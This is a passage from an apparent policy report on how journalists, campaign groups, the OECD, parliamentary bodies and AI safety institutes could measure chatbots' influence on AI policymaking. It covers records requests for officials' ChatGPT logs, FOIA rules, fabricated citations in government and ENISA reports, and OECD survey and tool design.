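Journalists and campaign groups could use prompt logs to track AI's influence on policy, and a few requests for them have succeeded. In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on and why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT's list of reasons included regulatory concerns.

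This is unusually direct evidence that a minister responsible for AI policy asked an AI system for advice on it, but it doesn't show that he adopted the advice. To look for signs that he did, someone would have to compare ChatGPT's list with Kyle's later speeches and the department's papers, and check what his officials had told him. The officials might well have given the same reasons, since businesses often complain about regulation.

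In response to a later request, the government said in 2026 that neither Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. But Narayan uses ChatGPT privately for "core research" and background information, according to Tech.eu. If he asks it at home how other countries license AI developers and remembers the answer at work, ChatGPT could influence his decisions even if the government's reply was accurate. The reply also covered only the two ministers, though a government spokesperson said that AI tools support the work they direct.

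### Logs from US states and cities

The largest release described so far came from Washington State. In 2025 reporters at two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, used the state's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from local governments. City staff had used ChatGPT to draft policy documents, summarise public comments and answer residents' emails. According to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham asking the state to fund a Native American tribe matched ChatGPT's text word for word. Because reporters had both the chat log and the letter, they could show that the letter used ChatGPT's wording, which an AI-text detector can't do from the letter alone.

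The Texas transportation department also released many conversations, but other bodies have refused. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) turned down a request from the legal group Democracy Forward for prompts and answers behind its policies, saying they were part of internal deliberations. Colorado Springs refused to give a television station its mayor's conversations.

A case in Pennsylvania shows how little a requester might get. The public broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. The governor's office rejected the requests, and in January 2026 the state's Office of Open Records largely agreed. It found that certain conversations employees had kept to themselves were exempt working papers, but that the exemption didn't cover every conversation staff had shared or reviewed as part of an official AI trial.

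WITF received one log, in which an employee asked ChatGPT to summarise a think tank's article on housing, then asked whether its proposals had worked in other states. ChatGPT's answer was favourable to the policies of California, Oregon and Washington. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* reports that the governor's new housing plan used similar language about restrictive zoning. The administration replied that the summary "did not meaningfully influence" the plan, so it didn't need to disclose any AI use.

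That may be true, because housing advocates often recommend the same reforms and the ideas in the summary came from the think tank. A better test would be whether the plan repeated something ChatGPT added, such as its praise for a particular state. One conversation also can't represent a government with about 300 ChatGPT licences and about 2,200 other employees using other AI tools.

### What counts as an agency record

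The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to federal agencies and covers "agency records". Under a 1989 Supreme Court decision, material counts as an agency record only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. To judge control, courts look at whether the agency can use or dispose of the material, whether staff relied on it, and whether it became part of the agency's files.

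Suppose an official at the Department of Commerce asks a chatbot whether a rule on AI chip exports should exempt small shipments. Whether FOIA covers the conversation depends largely on where it is stored and what she does with it. The table applies the analysis in the National Law Review, which is partly a prediction because, by September 2026, no court had published a decision applying FOIA or a state records law to officials' chatbot conversations.

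| Where the conversation is | Is it an agency record? |
|---|---|
| A system run by the agency, which can search or export the logs | Probably |
| An email or report into which she copied the answer | Very probably, for the part she copied |
| Her personal account | Uncertain; more likely if she used it for work and can still retrieve it |
| Only the developer's servers | Usually not, if the agency never obtained it |

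Records in a personal account are hard to obtain, partly because the agency may not know the account exists and usually has to rely on the official to search it. However, an appeals court has ruled that work emails aren't exempt from FOIA just because they are in a personal account.

Logs held only by a developer are even harder to get, because FOIA generally doesn't require an agency to obtain records from a private company. A contract that lets the agency export conversations might help. A requester can't use FOIA to get the logs directly from OpenAI, since the law applies only to federal agencies.

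Agencies can also withhold a record that meets the test. One exemption covers internal deliberations, which could include most conversations about a draft rule. Journalists often can't see such records, although an inspector general can.

Deletion is a further problem, since a request can only produce what still exists. It may also weaken the legal claim to the chats that remain. In 2021 an appeals court decided that browser histories on government computers weren't agency records, partly because employees largely controlled whether to keep them. An agency that lets staff delete their own chats could make a similar argument.

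Federal rules on preserving records don't clearly require officials to keep work conversations they have with chatbots on personal accounts. Section 2911 of title 44 of the US Code requires officials who send work messages from a personal account to copy them to an official one within 20 days. But it defines messages as communications between individuals, so a question to a chatbot may not count. Legislators could fix this by adding chatbot conversations to the definition and setting a minimum retention period, such as two years after the agency issues the final rule.

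### The complaint about the European Commission

RTÉ reported that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had complained to the European Ombudsman about the ChatGPT link in a Commission reply, but didn't report a decision.

ChatGPT often adds its name to the web addresses it supplies, which makes these links easy to recognise. If a document cites one, somebody probably used ChatGPT to find the source. The source may still be real and relevant, and the official may have read it carefully before citing it.

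The Ombudsman can ask to see the Commission's files, so she could find out more than the campaigners could. But her recommendations aren't binding, and a ruling that the Commission should disclose its AI use wouldn't show whether ChatGPT had changed what the Commission decided.

### From exposures to a regular series

These cases don't establish a trend. Reporters look where they expect a story, and after an embarrassing story about one department, they look harder at the others. A rise from two exposed documents one year to ten the next might reflect only the extra attention.

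A campaign group could produce figures that are comparable from year to year by choosing its sources in advance, such as every national AI strategy and every AI policy document from 20 governments, and checking all the references each year. If that came to 40 documents with 60 references each, the work would take about 200 hours at five minutes per reference. Software could match most of the references to library catalogues, leaving people to check the rest. Documents from before ChatGPT would provide a baseline.

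South Africa's Home Affairs department may be a useful starting point. It hired a law firm to review every policy document it has produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, according to *Two South African Home Affairs Officials Suspended After AI Hallucinations Found*. If the department published how many documents the firm checked and how many had fake references, outsiders could calculate how common they were in its policy documents.

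The share of documents with fake references would soon measure carelessness more than AI use. After two scandals, South African departments will presumably check their bibliographies, so the share could fall from 10% to 1% even if officials used ChatGPT just as much.

Regular requests for prompt logs would be more informative but less consistent. A group could ask the same 30 public bodies every year for their AI policy staff's chatbot conversations from one week. The group should choose the week at random after it has passed, so that staff couldn't know to avoid chatbots that week, but soon enough that the logs still exist.

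If 12 of the 30 bodies release logs in the first year and 20 in the second, the total number of conversations could rise sharply even if nobody used chatbots more. The group would need to compare only the bodies that released logs in both years, and publish the refusal rate separately. This could work reasonably well in places like Washington State. For federal AI policy, the exemption for deliberations would probably leave too little to count.

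Even a good series of logs would take a long time to read. If the requests produced 5,000 pages a year and each page took a minute, one person would need about 83 hours before comparing anything with a draft. A newspaper is unlikely to pay for that every year if it usually finds that little has changed. Campaign groups and universities are probably better suited to the repeated work, and journalists could investigate unusual results.

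### Funding

News organisations can have financial ties to AI developers, which can bias their coverage for or against those developers. In December 2023 Axel Springer, which owns Politico, agreed to let OpenAI use its articles in return for payment. The same month, the New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles without permission. News24 belongs to a subsidiary of Naspers, a large technology investor that also hosted the AI governance symposium where the South African official discussed the redraft. There is no sign that this affected News24's reporting on the references.

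Public broadcasters obtained the Washington and Pennsylvania logs. Their funding became less secure in July 2025, when the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had set aside for public broadcasting. The cut makes slow, uncertain work like a records request harder to justify.

Campaign groups may be independent of developers but still have strong views on AI policy. McCrindle, for instance, argues in his article that corporations have too much power over technology. A group like his might be more thorough in checking a draft that favours industry than one it likes. It would help if the group published its list of documents before starting and also reported the ones with no problems. Any monitor in this category should also name its donors and any AI company that licenses its work.

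### The four tests

| Test | Journalists | Campaign groups |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Excellent for published documents; patchy for prompt logs | Similar; some can also sue for records |
| Independence from developers | Depends on owners and licensing deals | Depends on donors |
| Technical capacity | Strong at checking sources and interviewing; little time for large sets of logs | Better placed to repeat a check; may need help with statistics |
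| Shared model dependence | Low if people check the sources and read the logs | The same |

The volume of material could lead journalists to rely on the same models as the people they investigate. A reporter with thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations might ask ChatGPT to find the important ones, and it could miss advice that it would have given too. Asking a chatbot whether a reference exists is also risky. News24 contacted journal editors instead, which is slower but doesn't depend on any model.

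The ChatGPT conversations behind South Africa's draft would be a good target for a records request. Officials have acknowledged the editing, and the department's investigators have reason to keep any logs that survive. South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act gives people a right to request government records, but it lets departments withhold advice given while making policy. If the department released the conversations, researchers could check whether ChatGPT supplied some of the seven institutions as well as the references.

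## The OECD and other international bodies

The institutions discussed so far mostly study one country at a time, so their figures would be hard to compare. An international body could ask dozens of governments the same question. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, already collects information about national AI policies this way. But it can't force a government to answer, and several of its AI tools run on OpenAI's models.

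### The policy database

Governments have sent the OECD descriptions of their AI policies since 2019. Each country can appoint national contact points, who describe its strategies, laws and programmes in an online form. The OECD's database of these policies covered over 800 initiatives by February 2023, according to its guidance for contact points. The database's replacement, the Policy Navigator, covers 2,297 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* (2026).

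OECD analysts also add and update entries. New submissions appear online immediately, and analysts and contact points review them afterwards. Contact points validate their country's data twice a year, but nobody at the OECD checks whether the policies work. *Table 1*, an outside count of 62 governments' entries in the older database, had to exclude blank entries and duplicates, including two entries for the same Argentine plan.

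The form could easily include a question about AI use. The 2023 version already asked whether each initiative had received private funding and whether anyone had evaluated it. However, contact points who couldn't answer a mandatory question could leave it blank and email the OECD, so a blank wouldn't necessarily mean "no".

### How the incident monitor sorts the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news about harm from AI. Language models do most of the sorting, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* names only OpenAI models. The news comes from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".

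1. The monitor retrieves events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same models classify the individual articles. If most of them get a different label from the event, the event takes their label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and checks whether the event is already in the monitor.

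An incident is an event in which AI directly or indirectly injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates certain rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. South Africa's withdrawn AI policy doesn't fit either definition well. If nobody noticed AI's influence on a policy, it wouldn't make the news.

The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days. In South Africa, a month passed between News24's story about the fake references and the department's statement that officials had used ChatGPT, so the monitor would probably treat the two as separate events.

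The OECD could add a category for AI errors in official documents, but the results would still depend on what journalists cover. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall just because journalists write more about something else.

The OECD doesn't independently verify the news stories. If it wanted to check the models, it should start with the events that GPT-4o mini discards, because they never reach GPT-4o. Staff could read a random sample of 200 of them. If none was relevant, the share of relevant events among all the discards would probably be below 1.5%.

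### Governments' reports of AI in policymaking

The best international figures on AI in policymaking come from the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). In its latest survey, 13 of 36 member countries said they used AI to support policymaking, compared with 11 of 33 in 2023. The later survey included three more countries (Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland), so a rise of two isn't much evidence of growth.

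Thirteen countries also said they used generative AI to draft or help create policy documents, and 15 said they used it to produce reports or summaries to inform decisions. One British tool, Parlex, finds what members of parliament have said about a subject, so that officials can refine a policy before they introduce it.

These figures cover policy on every subject, and a country with one pilot in one ministry counts the same as a country where every ministry uses a chatbot. The data also end in December 2024, before Canada used models to sort responses on its AI strategy. Germany and the United States didn't take part.

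An earlier OECD chapter, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* (2025), examined 200 uses of AI in government and found relatively few in policymaking. The OECD cautions that the sample can't support general conclusions. Delegates from member governments suggested that some kinds of AI have become so ordinary that officials no longer think to report them. If that happened with chatbots, reported use could fall while actual use rose.

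### Two answers for the same practice

The OECD could ask every government the same question, such as "In the past year, did your government use AI to draft policy on AI?" It would need to define the terms so that governments interpret them in the same way.

Officials in two governments might each use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise 12 foreign laws and list possible exemptions for an AI bill. Both groups choose an exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees from Copilot's list and write the clause themselves. If asked whether AI helped write the bill, one government could honestly answer "yes" because Copilot suggested part of it, while the other could honestly answer "no" because people wrote every sentence.

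Narrower questions about a named document would remove most of the difference:

| Question | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Did your government use AI to draft policy on AI? | Yes | No |
| Did anyone working on this bill use generative AI to find or summarise sources? | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone use it to suggest provisions? | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone use it to write or edit the text? | No | No |

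The question about provisions is the most useful for tracking influence, because its answers would include the exemption even though Copilot wrote none of the clause.

The OECD would also need to define "your government" and "policy on AI". ChatGPT wrote Costa Rica's AI bill for legislators, so a contact point in a ministry could truthfully say that the government hadn't used AI to draft it. The database's guidance accepts, for example, a data protection law that mentions automated decisions, but governments might disagree about whether such a law counts as AI policy.

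The OECD's new questionnaire on national AI policies combines "No" and "Don't know" in one answer option. That may be fine for a question about whether a country has an AI strategy, but for a question about chatbots, it would put a ministry that had asked all its drafters in the same category as one that had asked nobody. A separate "Don't know" option would be better, followed by the question "Whom did you ask?"

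### Consent and checking

Member governments would have to agree to answer. A committee of their representatives oversees the OECD's work on public governance, and it approved and declassified the 2025 study of the 200 uses before publication, according to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*. There is no sign that the committee softened the study. But governments that recently saw South Africa's minister withdraw a policy might resist a question that could embarrass them.

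The OECD could start with governments that volunteer and publish only totals. Withholding individual answers would protect these governments but prevent outsiders from checking any particular answer. A reasonable compromise would be to publish totals for the first two rounds and each country's answers after that, with all participants agreeing to this in advance.

Someone would also need to check the answers. Canada and Costa Rica are OECD members with well-documented cases, so the OECD could include the documents from those cases in a trial. If Canada's contact point answered that nobody had used AI to summarise responses to the AI consultation, either the question or the way the government had answered it would need work.

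For other countries, the OECD could pick 50 of the listed documents at random and ask a drafter of each the same questions, without showing them the contact point's answers. If the drafter and the contact point disagreed about 15 of the 50, the national totals would be unreliable. An AI-text detector could also flag documents where everyone had denied using AI to write the text.

### A tool that recommends AI policies

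The OECD is also supplying AI tools to the people who write AI policy. Its AI Policy Toolkit, which it is piloting in 2026, helps officials find gaps in their country's AI policies and suggests examples from other countries. An official who wants to create an oversight body, for instance, can see up to three examples from her region and up to ten worldwide. She can then choose a document and ask an OpenAI model questions about it.

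If the Toolkit tended to suggest voluntary codes and omit binding rules, it could influence AI policy in many countries at once. There is no evidence that it does this, and the OECD has tried to reduce the risk by showing the model's answers beside the original pages and not ranking policies by quality.

The selection of examples could be a weak point. Software first searches for documents that may be relevant, then three OpenAI models judge each one. OECD analysts review the uncertain cases, but documents that all three models reject are discarded without review.

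If each model wrongly rejected 10% of relevant documents and their errors were independent, all three would reject the same relevant document about once in 1,000 cases. If their errors were identical, this would happen 100 times in 1,000. The true figure is probably in between, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make similar mistakes. The OECD hasn't yet tested the three models against a fixed set of human judgements, though it plans to use its analysts' corrections for this. Those corrections cover only documents the analysts saw, so the analysts should also read a sample of the rejected ones.

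The Toolkit's tests use logged questions from users, so the OECD also holds something few other monitors have, at least some prompt logs from people interested in AI policy. If enough of those users are officials, the OECD could publish yearly totals of what they ask about. It could also look for cases where a government asked about an exemption and later adopted it. Governments would need to know about this in advance, and some might then use ChatGPT instead.

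The OECD interviewed 14 government officials and development agency staff while designing the Toolkit, and reports that many were already using AI chatbots for exploratory research. The sample is tiny, but the participants came from places like digital ministries and telecoms regulators, so they are closer to AI policymaking than the people in most surveys of public servants.

### Developers in the expert groups

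The OECD takes advice on AI from a network of experts, some of them from industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has co-chaired its group on classifying AI systems. Developers know their systems well, so it makes sense to consult them on technical definitions. They should have less say in a survey about their products' influence on AI rules, because a small change to what it counts, such as excluding "editing assistance", could leave out much of the use it was meant to find.

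The OECD has another reason to stay on good terms with developers. It runs a reporting framework, launched by the G7 group of large economies, in which developers voluntarily describe how they manage risks. A developer that disliked the OECD's findings could stop taking part.

A group of statisticians, legislative drafters and auditors could write the questions for a survey of AI influence. Developers could comment publicly on a draft. The OECD should tell readers which models it used to process the answers, as it already does for the incident monitor and the Toolkit.

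### Surveys of parliaments

Parliaments need a separate survey, because a ministry's contact point may know little about how legislators work. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) already has one, the *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025), which asked parliaments 77 questions about technology and included a section on AI. The IPU says the resulting report covers 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries, plus two supranational parliaments.

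The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* gives preliminary results in which 88% of parliaments reported using AI. That figure could include uses like transcribing debates, so the share using AI to write laws may be lower.

A parliament's IT department often leads the survey work. It should know which AI products the parliament has bought, but it may not know that a member's assistant used her own Claude account to draft an amendment. IPU's *From vision to action* describes a poll at a November 2025 conference in Malaysia, in which most participating parliaments were still at an early stage with AI. Some were using it informally, without any policies.

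In its survey, the IPU already asks parliaments whether their systems for managing bills can handle every version of a bill. It publishes the data openly, so anyone could list the parliaments where a researcher might find successive drafts.

The EU's parliaments also answered a separate questionnaire for the *45th Bi-annual Report* (2026) of COSAC, a conference of their EU affairs committees. The report has a chapter on AI tools. The questionnaire was due on 9 February 2026, six days before the IPU's, so a researcher could compare the answers. If a parliament reported a drafting tool in one survey and none in the other, the most likely explanation would be different wording or different respondents, since little could have changed in six days.

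### The UN panel and the network of institutes

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. Its job is to summarise existing research on AI's non-military opportunities, risks and effects, but it may not prescribe policies.

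The panel could bring together the studies on persuasion, AI-text detection and shared errors, and point out that nobody has measured slant in the advice that real officials receive. This might encourage someone to fund such a study. But the panel has no right to see governments' drafts or prompt logs, and there is still little research for it to summarise.

The international network of AI safety institutes is better suited to producing new evidence. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In late 2025 its members gave it a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. The members have already tested models together in several languages.

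They could do the same with the proposed trial of how chatbots change officials' views. AISI would need about 420 officials to run it alone, but five countries could each recruit 84. The officials would assess the same licensing proposal, translated where necessary. The combined sample could show an average effect, but it would be too small to compare the five countries reliably. China isn't a member, so the results would provide little evidence about policymaking there.

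### Fabricated sources at ENISA

International bodies' own reports can also contain AI errors. In October and November 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published two reports containing fabricated sources. Researchers at a German university, the Westfälische Hochschule, became suspicious when links in the reports didn't work. Der Spiegel reported that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*.

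One link supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacker group. The web address contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The mismatch is better evidence of AI use than a dead link alone, since websites often move or delete real pages.

ENISA admitted the errors and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". That could be true, because a model asked to tidy footnotes can also change the links. Outsiders can't tell whether AI also affected the analysis without seeing the earlier drafts.

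The October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, was the agency's annual review of cyber threats. In its methodology, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) promised to cite primary sources in footnotes as much as possible. ENISA later revised the report and corrected some of the links, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford. The change log has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and each reads only "References edited". A reader who saw only the revised version couldn't tell from the log which references had changed or that AI was involved. A monitor should therefore save documents on the day they come out.

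These reports concern cybersecurity, but their claims can affect AI policy. For example, Boutemeur and colleagues write that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up over 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. A legislator could easily quote that figure in a debate on AI, so readers need to be able to find the evidence for it.

As with South Africa's draft, a small random check would probably have caught the problem. Checking 60 of the 492 footnotes at random would have given a 97% chance of finding a wrong one. The OECD and the IPU should check their own reports this way before asking governments about theirs.

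### The four tests

| Test | OECD | IPU | UN panel | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Broad, but only what governments agree to report; some logs from its Toolkit | Broad for parliaments; little on individual bills | Published research | Joint experiments; no right to drafts or logs |
| Independence from developers | Moderate; developers advise it and supply its models | No obvious dependence | Depends on the experts' other jobs | Members rely on developers for early access to models |
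| Technical capacity | Strong on international surveys | Experienced in surveying parliaments | Strong on reviewing research | Strong on testing models |
| Shared model dependence | High for the incident monitor and Toolkit; low for a survey that people analyse | Low if people analyse the answers | Depends on how the experts work | Low if it measures people's views directly |

The OECD's dependence on its members is probably a bigger obstacle than its ties to AI developers, because it can switch to another company's model but can't replace a government that declines to answer. After the OECD's latest survey, Canada asked it to update the data on who had helped develop Canada's AI strategy for government, and it did. The correction may well have been right, but if the OECD asks governments about AI use, it should keep the original answer visible beside any later one.
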